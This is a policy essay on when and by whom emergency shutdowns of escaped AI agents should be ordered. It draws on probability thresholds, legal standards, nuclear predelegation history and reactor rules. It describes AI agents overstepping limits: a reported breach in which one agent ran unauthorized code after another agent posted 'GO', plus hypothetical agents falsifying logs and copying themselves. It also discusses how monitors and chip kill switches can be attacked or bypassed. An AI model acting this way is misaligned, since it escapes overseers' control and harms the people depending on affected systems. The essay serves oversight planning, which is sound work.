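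The starting probability matters just as much. If several hospitals have already reported intrusions, the probability of a real escape might be 10 percent before any monitor raises an alarm. One alarm would then raise it to 91 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of the starting probability for a serious AI escape, and that probability may well rise as companies deploy more agents.

A single alarm has a 9 percent chance of signaling a real escape, which exceeds the 4 percent threshold for the regional shutdown. Officials who followed the formula would order between 11 and 12 shutdowns for each real escape, at a total cost of about $23 billion, to prevent an average of $50 billion in harm. However, few governments could survive ordering ten shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary.

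The false alarms would also do harm by making later orders less effective. After several, data center operators might stall, call their lawyers or quietly keep some machines running. If that cut the chance that a shutdown would succeed from 50 percent to 20 percent, the threshold would rise to 10 percent, and a single alarm would no longer justify a shutdown.

A government considering automatic shutdowns could work out in advance what rate of false alarms it would accept. *RESCUE* (2026), a robotics paper, does this for monitors that stop a robot when it seems to be failing at a task. Stopping early avoids continuing a doomed attempt, but a false alarm wastes a good attempt, and the robot has to be reset and started again. Above a certain rate of false alarms, it is better never to intervene. Restarting a cloud region is much harder than resetting a robot, so the acceptable rate would presumably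 be much lower.

### When to wait an hour

An official can also investigate for an hour before deciding. That is worthwhile if the inquiry would save more, on average, than the delay would cost:

> chance that the inquiry clears the alarm × C > p × extra harm from an hour's delay

The extra harm is the harm that an immediate order would have prevented but a later one would not.

In the case of the regional shutdown after a single alarm, p is 9 percent. Suppose an hour of calls to the developer and the building's operator has a 30 percent chance of showing that the alarm was false. Waiting then saves an average of $0.6 billion, which is 30 percent of the shutdown's $2 billion cost. If a real agent would do an extra $1 billion of harm during that hour, waiting costs an average of $0.09 billion, so the official should wait.

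The answer changes if the agent is copying itself to other buildings. Suppose an hour's delay would cut the chance that the shutdown works from 50 percent to 40 percent. With $100 billion at stake, the delay would raise expected losses by $10 billion if the danger is real, or by $0.9 billion after allowing for the chance that it isn't. The official should now order the shutdown immediately, even though the agent has done no more visible damage than before.

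If an inquiry doesn't clear the alarm, the alarm is more likely to be real. Provided the inquiry never clears a real escape, the probability p that the escape is real rises from 9 to about 13 percent after the first hour. The second hour is usually less useful, because officials will already have made the most informative calls.

Tests that find nothing wrong are weak evidence of safety when the dangerous behavior is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing a regulator would need before releasing a model. The regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe model would do harm about once in 100 tests, the regulator needs at least 915 tests with no failures. If it would do harm once in 10,000 tests, the regulator needs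 more than 92,000. Officials would face the same problem when deciding whether to switch a withdrawn model back on, and could easily do so too soon.

### Legal standards of proof

Statutes express the required certainty in words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state courts, translated six common standards into percentages.

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average | Standard deviation |
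|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Briefly stopping a person | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Ordinary civil case | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Substantial probability | Injunction, or detention before trial | 55% | 17.6 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 7 points |

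The judges came from training conferences and were not a random sample. They also disagreed most about the standards judges apply before a trial, when their decisions are most like emergency ones. In a 1982 survey, federal judges put reasonable suspicion at only 31 percent. The Supreme Court has refused to give probable cause a number, and the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* treats it as a standard that can fall below 50 percent.

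Even the weakest of these standards is far above the 4 or 5 percent in the worked cases. A law that required clear and convincing evidence of a coming catastrophe would block many shutdowns that the formula would justify. But standards of proof usually apply to facts, such as whether a person committed a crime, while p also depends partly on a forecast. A statute could require fairly strong evidence that an AI agent has escaped and is running in a particular building, but only a much lower probability that it will cause catastrophic harm.

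The British amendment known as NC12 comes close to this. The minister needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system has contributed to a compromise of important computers, and that the compromise carries a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale harm. The US Supreme Court has described the substance of probable cause as "a reasonable ground for belief of guilt", so an American judge might take "reasonable grounds to believe" to mean about 50 percent, though a British court could read it differently. If a minister was 50 percent sure that an AI system was responsible, and thought such a compromise had a 20 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the overall probability would be 10 percent, which is enough for the regional shutdown in the first worked case.

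The American AI Kill Switch Act lets the homeland security secretary give an order once the secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". The phrase sets no level of proof. A court would probably ask whether the secretary had a reasonable basis, and might defer heavily during an emergency. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to record the estimated probability that a covered incident has occurred and the evidence for that estimate, which would at least give a judge something to examine later.

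"Imminent" describes when the harm will come, not how likely it is, so an attack that might be minutes away can still be unlikely. Under the waiting rule, a danger could be treated as imminent when another hour's delay would do more harm than another hour's inquiry is likely to prevent.

Officials should give each other probabilities in numbers as well as words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites a study of the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90 percent. Members of the public took the phrase to mean 65 to 75 percent. A minister deciding whether to order a shutdown might likewise underestimate a risk that an engineer calls "very likely".

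### Waiting for harm or acting on risk

One of the four kinds of incident in the American bill requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A trigger like this is easy to check and produces few false alarms, but the shutdown comes too late to prevent that first harm. If an agent's total damage started at $1 million and doubled every hour, it would pass $100 million within seven hours and $10 billion within another seven.

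Past harm is also an imperfect guide to whether a shutdown would help. An agent might do $150 million of damage in a few minutes and then stop, so a shutdown order would prevent nothing. Another might gain control of a power grid and do no damage for a week. The bill's other incident categories could cover the second agent, but they also cover trivial misbehavior.

The bill's section on the controls companies must maintain refers to "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident" and to measures matched to how severe and immediate that risk is (U.S. Congress). But its section on emergency orders requires the incident to have happened already. If Congress used the credible-risk wording in both sections, the secretary could act before an incident, though "credible" would need a definition.

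American courts have long accepted regulation based on risk. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers objected that the agency had not proved harm. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the agency did not have to prove it, because action under such a law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", according to the text on Justia. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* summarizes the ruling as saying that danger depends on both the size of the risk and the size of the harm, so a smaller risk can be enough if the harm would be greater. That is very close to multiplying p by H. But the lead rule came from a long public process, and a court might expect more of an official who had only an hour's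 evidence.

Laws that only require a report can have a much looser trigger, because an unnecessary report does little harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would cover near misses in which something other than the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm, such as the user's lack of skill. In Britain, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed a narrower trigger for data centers. Her amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would remove incidents that "could have had" a significant impact and keep those that have had one, are having one or are likely to (UK Parliament). That would spare companies some paperwork, but officials would lose much of the information they need to estimate how often alarms are real.

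### Where the formula breaks down

The formula can justify almost any shutdown if H is large enough. Suppose someone argues that a rogue AI could do $1,000 trillion of harm, several years of the whole world's output. The threshold for a $250 billion national disconnection then falls to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. In the monitoring example, the chance of a real escape was one in 1,000 before any alarm sounded, so an official who accepted the $1,000 trillion figure would disconnect the country with no evidence.

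The estimate of H is therefore the most open to abuse and the hardest to check. One remedy is break-even analysis, which runs the calculation backward to find how large H must be to justify the shutdown. With p at 9 percent and an even chance of success, the national disconnection makes sense only if the harm would exceed about $5.6 trillion. Officials can ask whether anything this agent has done, or could plausibly do, would cause that much damage. That question is still difficult, but people can use evidence to argue about it.

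A formula that counts only money is a poor way to weigh deaths. American agencies commonly value a statistical life at somewhat more than $10 million. At that rate, 30 patients dying because of the regional shutdown would add about $0.3 billion to its cost and raise the threshold only from 4 to 4.6 percent. Many people would want far stronger evidence before causing 30 deaths. Officials could instead compare the deaths a shutdown would cause with the deaths it would prevent. If there is a 9 percent probability that the agent would kill people and an even chance that a shutdown would stop it, a shutdown that would kill 30 people saves lives on average only if the agent would otherwise kill more than about 670.

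Effects on people's rights are even harder to weigh. If an order cuts millions of people off from news and from each other, a dollar figure can't settle whether it is acceptable, and human-rights law requires officials to use a milder measure if one would work. The formula should therefore be a minimum test. An order that fails it is almost certainly a mistake, but one that passes could still be unlawful or wrong.

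### The precautionary principle

Some scholars think multiplying probabilities by harms is the wrong approach when the worst outcome is catastrophic. They favor the precautionary principle, which started in environmental law. Governments have since applied it to public health and dangerous technologies, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* extends it to AI.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong version of the principle for risks of "ruin", meaning total and irreversible harm such as human extinction. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so any real chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They also object to waiting for evidence, because the first clear evidence of ruin would be the ruin itself. Small risks also accumulate with repetition. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look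 tolerable once, but after 10,000 such risks the probability of ruin is about 63 percent.

They would limit the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. Thefts from a few hundred organizations by the hypothetical agent on leased servers would probably count as local harm, but the harm from an agent that could disable power grids around the world might not.

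The precautionary principle is less helpful when the precaution is itself dangerous. Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action, but in an AI emergency, leaving the agent running and cutting off a country's electricity could both cause widespread and lasting harm. If each option has some chance of ruin and ruin counts as infinitely bad, then both options are infinitely bad and officials have no reason to prefer either.

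*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines a related rule, maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The rule appeals to people facing Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Lawfare, a law and security publication, has published an argument for regulating AI on this basis.

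Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, discusses a defense of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The defense comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls. Gardiner would follow the rule when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, the threat is realistic, and people would give up little that they care about by avoiding it. Disconnecting one tenant's servers for an afternoon could easily meet these conditions. A national disconnection would fail the last one because people would lose too much that they care about.

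Sunstein's main criticism is that precautions against the worst case can be very costly, destroy large benefits and create new risks. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left to address serious harms that were very likely. He also points out that two favorite examples from the older literature, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly dated. Taleb and colleagues had called for severe limits on those crops.

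Sunstein accepts strong precautions against a catastrophe whose probability is unknown when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That attitude is easier to accept for regulation, where excessive caution mostly wastes money and opportunities, than for a shutdown that might kill patients and make operators less willing to obey the next order.

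A moderate version of the precautionary principle is compatible with the formula. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures", which leaves room for weighing costs. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reconciles weak versions of the two principles by counting what society loses when it wrongly blocks a technology. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself favor early action, because the costs of acting early often only add up, while harm in a complex system can multiply, as infections do in a pandemic. This is a good argument for adding safeguards to a model early, but a weaker one for a long shutdown of a region, because the harm from the shutdown can also multiply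 as backup supplies run out and one service brings down another.

### Stronger evidence for costlier measures

Comparing a shutdown with doing nothing makes drastic measures look better than they are, because officials usually have a milder option. The better question is whether the extra protection is worth the extra cost:

> p > extra cost ÷ (extra chance of success × H)

The table applies this to a danger of $100 billion, again with invented figures.

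| Measure | Cost | Chance of success | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one tenant's servers | $10 million | 40% | 0.025% | – |
| Close the data center | $200 million | 42% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Shut down the region | $2 billion | 50% | 4% | 22.5% |

A single alarm, which implies a 9 percent chance that the emergency is real, would easily justify disconnecting the tenant but not quite justify closing the building. Two alarms that share many causes of error would raise the chance to 15 percent, enough to close the building but not to shut down the region. Two independent alarms would raise it to 90 percent, enough to justify the regional shutdown.

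The results depend heavily on how likely each measure is to work. If investigators learned that the agent was already running in several buildings, disconnecting one tenant would achieve much less, and the regional shutdown would need weaker evidence. The evidence needed for a national disconnection would also change if the potential damage were $10 trillion and the chance of preventing it were 30 percent with a regional shutdown and 50 percent with a national disconnection. The national disconnection would then need a probability of about 12 percent that the threat was real, not the 5 percent in the first set of cases.

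A measure that officials can quickly reverse needs less evidence, because they can end it once they discover a false alarm. Suppose the regional shutdown costs $2 billion for a full day, and an inquiry would expose a false alarm within six hours. A mistake would cost about $0.5 billion, ignoring the cost of restarting, and the threshold for choosing a shutdown over doing nothing would fall from 4 percent to about 1 percent. If the order also destroyed equipment and data worth $8 billion, a mistake would cost $8.5 billion and the threshold would be about 17.5 percent.

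Cutting the power to a whole country would be the hardest shutdown to justify. Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification first, and thinks the threat must be worse than the catastrophe that the shutdown would almost certainly cause. The formula also requires strong evidence when a shutdown would do that much harm. If it would do $4 trillion of harm and have an even chance of preventing $10 trillion of harm, officials would need to be 80 percent sure the danger is real, which is more than most judges mean by clear and convincing evidence. If it would do more than $5 trillion of harm, no evidence would be strong enough.

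## Should the power to order a shutdown be delegated in advance?

Even when the evidence justifies a shutdown, it can be delayed if the only person who may order it is asleep or on a plane. Governments can avoid that delay by predelegation, which means authorizing a subordinate in advance to make a grave decision under stated conditions without asking again. American presidents secretly delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in this way from the 1950s. Their experience supports delegating the smaller shutdown measures, which are easy to undo, but not the larger ones.

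### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this the always/never dilemma, because steps toward one goal usually hinder the other. A lock that needs a code from Washington stops a reckless officer from firing, but it also stops a loyal one if an attack has destroyed Washington.

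Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare ways to cope with a dead or unreachable president. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and the cabinet, few of whom would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Passing command down the military hierarchy would be legally doubtful, and if communications failed and then came back, several people might each believe they were in charge.

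Predelegation was cheap and had a stronger legal basis. The president kept his formal authority, set the conditions and could retake control once someone reached him. But a commander had to have everything needed to give a valid launch order, so his subordinates could not have told an unauthorized order from an authorized one.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In late 1956, Dwight Eisenhower let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled most of the long-range bombers and missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

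The text sent to the Strategic Air Command appears in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. A commander could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his successor. He had to make sure he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority ended as soon as he could reach the president. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, he needed authenticated proof that the attack had happened.

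The conditions were looser for forces abroad. The commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-led forces were overwhelming his troops with conventional weapons (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

Eisenhower worried that a commander would overreact. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that in December 1958 he asked his advisers what would happen if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He recalled the USS Panay, a gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, and did not want a similar incident to grow into a major attack.

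Eisenhower also worried about how far down the chain of command the authority might spread. One 1958 draft raised the possibility of giving it to the commanders of some joint task forces, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Eisenhower thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions.

He had some reason to worry. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes gathering for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, which none of the declassified conditions allowed.

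The instructions gave commanders the most freedom where a mistake would do the least harm. By 1964, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, commanders could act alone only against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Before any wider use, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as he could without losing his command.

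### How later presidents changed them

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in force, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He still recommended updated instructions the next year, and Lyndon Johnson approved them.

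By then the instructions were code-named Furtherance. According to Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved a more limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

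A commander who followed the old orders exactly could have caused a catastrophe, because they gave him no smaller option. The same could happen in an AI emergency if a government had prepared only a regional disconnection, because even a cautious duty officer would have to choose between that and doing nothing.

The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the instructions in 1976. Whether any remain in force is still secret.

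### Letters of last resort and Perimeter

In Britain, the prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, who keeps it in a safe and opens it only if a nuclear war seems to have destroyed the government. The letter may tell the commander what to do or leave the choice to him. If the letter is never opened, it is destroyed, though accounts differ on whether this happens at the end of the prime minister's term or of the submarine's tour.

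A sealed letter would be a poor way to arrange a shutdown, because companies would have to know beforehand whose order to obey and have equipment ready to carry it out. But the British practice has the advantage of making every new prime minister think afresh about the decision.

The Soviet Union came closer to automation with a system called Perimeter. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the system as semi-automatic. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that it relied so heavily on automation and left launch orders to so few people.

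Perimeter treated silence from the leadership as evidence of an attack. In an AI emergency, silence might mean only that a phone network had failed, perhaps because of an earlier shutdown order.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Early on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack. William Odom, a military aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were coming. Odom soon called back to say the number was 2,200, according to Robert Gates, a former colleague of Brzezinski's. The National Security Archive puts the number on the screens at 1,400.

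Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom phoned Brzezinski again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him aboard.

The attack looked real because test software had sent data simulating a real attack to the live warning displays. NORAD never managed to reproduce exactly how this happened. A security test of an AI system could cause similar confusion if the people running it did not warn the official on duty.

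The next major alarm was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. But the numbers changed at random, different command posts saw different attacks, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced the error to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some zeros with twos. The error recurred three days later, while engineers were looking for the cause.

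The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983. A new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether he thought the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

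People disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated them, concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people caught the machines' mistakes. GAO, Congress's audit office, later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. His point is strong, because an official who already expects an AI agent to escape will more easily believe a false report that one has escaped.

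NORAD's handling of routine alarms is encouraging. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days. Only four led to a threat assessment conference with more senior officials, and none led to the final stage, a conference with the president. Duty officers could take precautions such as starting engines but could not launch a nuclear attack.

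### Two kinds of sensor

American missile warning relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars tracked the missile a few minutes later. The rule of checking one against the other is called dual phenomenology. The sensors respond to different physical phenomena, so they tend to make different mistakes. For example, sunlight on clouds can set off a heat sensor, but a radar will not track it as a missile.

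Radar can also give false warnings. On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine's missile would land off Oregon. It had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The duty officer did not raise the alarm to the highest level, partly because no second radar confirmed the track. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

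In June 1980, officers at the Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's analysis with data that came straight from the satellites and some of the radars. The comparison exposed the fault in NORAD's equipment, though it did not provide a second kind of evidence, since both came from the same sensors. The command then required the duty officer, under most conditions, to make this comparison before alerting the bomber crews.

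An official deciding whether to shut down an AI system could require two kinds of evidence, such as developer logs that show an agent planning an attack and a victim's server records that show the attack arriving. Two monitors that read the same logs would count as only one kind. The official should also see some of the evidence directly instead of relying only on the developer's summary.

Requiring a second kind of evidence can delay a response too long. Missiles from a nearby submarine might arrive soon after the second sensor detected them, and an AI agent might finish copying itself while officials waited for a hospital to find its records. The requirement makes sense for closing a building, but not for pausing one agent.

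### How far the nuclear analogy holds

In 2017, Feaver and Geers applied the nuclear history to cyberattacks. They found that the case for predelegation is strongest for defensive measures, especially on a country's own networks, where defenders can block an attack without knowing who is behind it. When malicious code got into American military computers in 2008, the Pentagon banned its personnel worldwide from using USB flash drives without being sure who was responsible for the code.

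A shutdown is usually defensive in this sense, and most of its effects, unlike those of a missile launch, are reversible. A cloud provider can reconnect a tenant's servers, for example. This is the best reason to let a fairly junior official order a shutdown. It is a weaker reason for larger shutdowns, because disconnecting a whole region can kill patients and some data may be lost permanently.

A domestic shutdown is also unlikely to start a war. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses a recognized red line. By contrast, switching off servers in Virginia would give another government little reason to retaliate, unless its own services ran on them.

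The power to shut down AI systems is easier to misuse than the power to fire nuclear weapons, because a shutdown affects the government's own citizens. A general had little to gain at home from firing a nuclear weapon. An official with power over data centers could use it to punish a company or silence critics, and might persuade himself that he was protecting the public. He should therefore hold the power only for a short time, and someone else should check how he uses it.

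The original reason for nuclear predelegation is much weaker for AI. Eisenhower feared that an attack would kill him before he could give an order. In most AI emergencies, the head of government would be alive and reachable by phone. An AI agent that disrupted communications, or an earlier shutdown, could make the leader unreachable. Even then, authority over the largest measures should pass to the legal successor rather than to whoever is on duty.

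Private companies complicate delegation because they own the equipment that would be shut down. Bomber crews were already under a general's command, but an official who orders a shutdown may have to persuade a stranger at a colocation center. Delegating the power in advance saves little time unless the company knows whom to obey and how to check that the order is real. This check is also a safeguard because staff can question an absurd order or notice a forged one, though they can also use the procedure to stall.

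Forged orders are a realistic danger. During the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on the company's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and continued, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). People under pressure make the same mistake, so officials and companies need a way to verify orders that doesn't depend on a familiar voice or a plausible email.

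Someone could also cause a false alarm deliberately. Few people could have gained by tricking the United States into a nuclear launch, but a competitor, an extortionist or a foreign government might gain a lot from an unnecessary shutdown. The more mechanical the trigger, the easier it would be to set off. An attacker could also cause so many false alarms that officials ignored a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry when they asked whether controllers who were so good at spotting bad data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed it.

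### The grounding of flights on September 11

On September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, a mid-level official, stopped civilian flying across the United States. It was his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command center in Virginia. After the second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m., controllers in the Northeast stopped departures in their areas. The command center stopped takeoffs nationwide at about 9:25. About 20 minutes later, after a plane struck the Pentagon, Sliney ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 landed without an accident.

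Sliney did not wait for White House approval, but the military wanted approval from the top before shooting down an airliner. Vice President Dick Cheney gave it after 10:10, too late to be useful because the last hijacked plane had already crashed. Even so, a junior officer probably should not have been free to make that decision alone, because there were thousands of harmless aircraft in the sky.

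This is the best civilian precedent for letting an official order a wide shutdown quickly, but much of its success came from arrangements that don't exist for AI. Pilots obey air traffic controllers every day, controllers know where the planes are, and every plane carries enough fuel to reach an airport. No government has controllers who routinely give instructions to data centers or know which hospitals depend on each one.

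Restarting was slower, and Sliney did not decide it alone. Commercial flights began to return two days later under new security rules. Congress soon gave the airlines $5 billion in aid and loan guarantees on top of that, because they had lost money from the grounding and from passengers' fear of flying.

### What reactor operators may do

American nuclear plants operate under detailed licenses, but federal rules let their staff depart from a license in an emergency. They may do so only if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and they see no obvious way to protect the public adequately within the license. A licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, and the plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

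The rule legally allows, but does not require, a trained person who knows the machinery to depart from the usual rules when they can see that following them would be dangerous. A similar rule could let a data center operator disconnect a tenant without fear of a lawsuit if the tenant's servers were plainly attacking a hospital. The operator would have to report the disconnection within an hour and would need a separate reason to disconnect anyone else.

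That would help a company that wants to act but worries about its contracts. An official would still need the power to order a shutdown when a company refuses.

Reactors also shut themselves down. In a common design, four sensors measure the same quantity, such as pressure, and control rods drop into the core when two of the readings cross a limit. One broken sensor therefore can't cause or prevent a shutdown. Some unnecessary shutdowns are acceptable because other power plants can usually replace the lost electricity. A whole region's network would have no such replacement if it shut down automatically.

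### Automatic shutdown of AI systems

OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but for now people make the decision. Its monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power, to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

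OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents found Hugging Face credentials on the 10th and were still expanding their access two days later. It might be too slow for a more capable agent, which is the best argument for an automatic pause. The existing rule already goes partway toward automation, because staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't decide.

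Automating a shutdown speeds up the response without making the monitor more accurate. Axios reported that METR, a research organization, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An automatic system would miss the same attacks as a person who relied on that monitor. It would also act on every false alarm before anybody could object.

People can also fail to act on a good warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Those rules are probably as valuable as faster software.

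In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a different kind of automatic shutdown, in which advanced AI chips would stop unless somebody renewed their authorization to run. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be strengthened against determined attempts to bypass them. The proposal has the same weakness as Perimeter, since losing the connection to the licensing office could stop the chips even if nobody had decided to shut them down. A long grace period would reduce that danger but make the system useless in an emergency that unfolds within hours.

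Automatic shutdown systems might also set one another off. Data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid together in 2024 and 2026 because their equipment responded similarly to the same disturbances. If large cloud providers used similar monitors, one misleading signal could pause services at all of them. Automatic shutdown should therefore be limited to one company and to the suspicious agents, at least until providers have tested how their systems interact.

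### Who should be able to order what

The table sets out one possible scheme, with measures listed from narrow to wide. Measures that would do more harm if ordered by mistake require a more senior person and stronger evidence. The time limits are judgments, since no government has tested such a scheme. Legislators would have to create several of the powers.

| Measure | Who | Trigger | Confirmation | Expiry | Review |
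|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent or revoke its credentials | The company's duty staff or an automatic monitor | One credible alarm | Staff check within 30 minutes, after the pause if necessary | 24 hours | Company; regulator if outsiders were harmed |
| Disconnect one tenant's servers | Duty officer at the national cyber agency | Signs that the servers are attacking outsiders | A victim's records match the provider's traffic records | 6 hours | Agency director, the same day |
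| Withdraw a model | Agency director | Dangerous agents based on the model that the developer can't or won't pause | Developer's logs and evidence from outside the company | 48 hours | Judge, before any renewal |
| Close a data center | Minister, or a named deputy if nobody can reach the minister within 30 minutes | Grave harm, and disconnecting the tenant failed or is impossible | Two kinds of evidence, and a check on hospitals and emergency services | 24 hours | Judge, before any renewal |
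| Disconnect a region or cut its power | Head of government or legal successor only | Danger of mass deaths that narrower measures can't stop | Two kinds of evidence, and advice from phone companies and the grid operator | 6 hours | Legislature and courts, as soon as they can meet |

The duty officer's power over a single tenant is the most useful part. It covers the hypothetical agent on leased servers, where the developer has no off switch and the firm believes the falsified logs. If the officer made a mistake, one company would lose a few hours of work. The officer could not pass the power to anyone else, and a superior could cancel the order at any time.

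When a shutdown order expires, service might return while the agent is still on the machines. Someone one level above the official who gave the order should therefore decide before the deadline whether to renew it, and should need fresh evidence to renew it. The decision should go to someone else partly because the official who ordered the shutdown may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

The delegation should also expire. In 1968, the Furtherance orders still called for attacking both China and the Soviet Union, even though Johnson's advisers thought this was dangerous. A government could make every shutdown delegation lapse after a year, or when a new head of government takes office, and require a successful drill before renewing it.

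American presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority, but they never published the nuclear ones. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any existed. A government has less reason to keep shutdown delegations secret. It could publish which officials hold the power, what would trigger its use and how long an order lasts, and keep only the verification codes and the monitors' exact settings secret.
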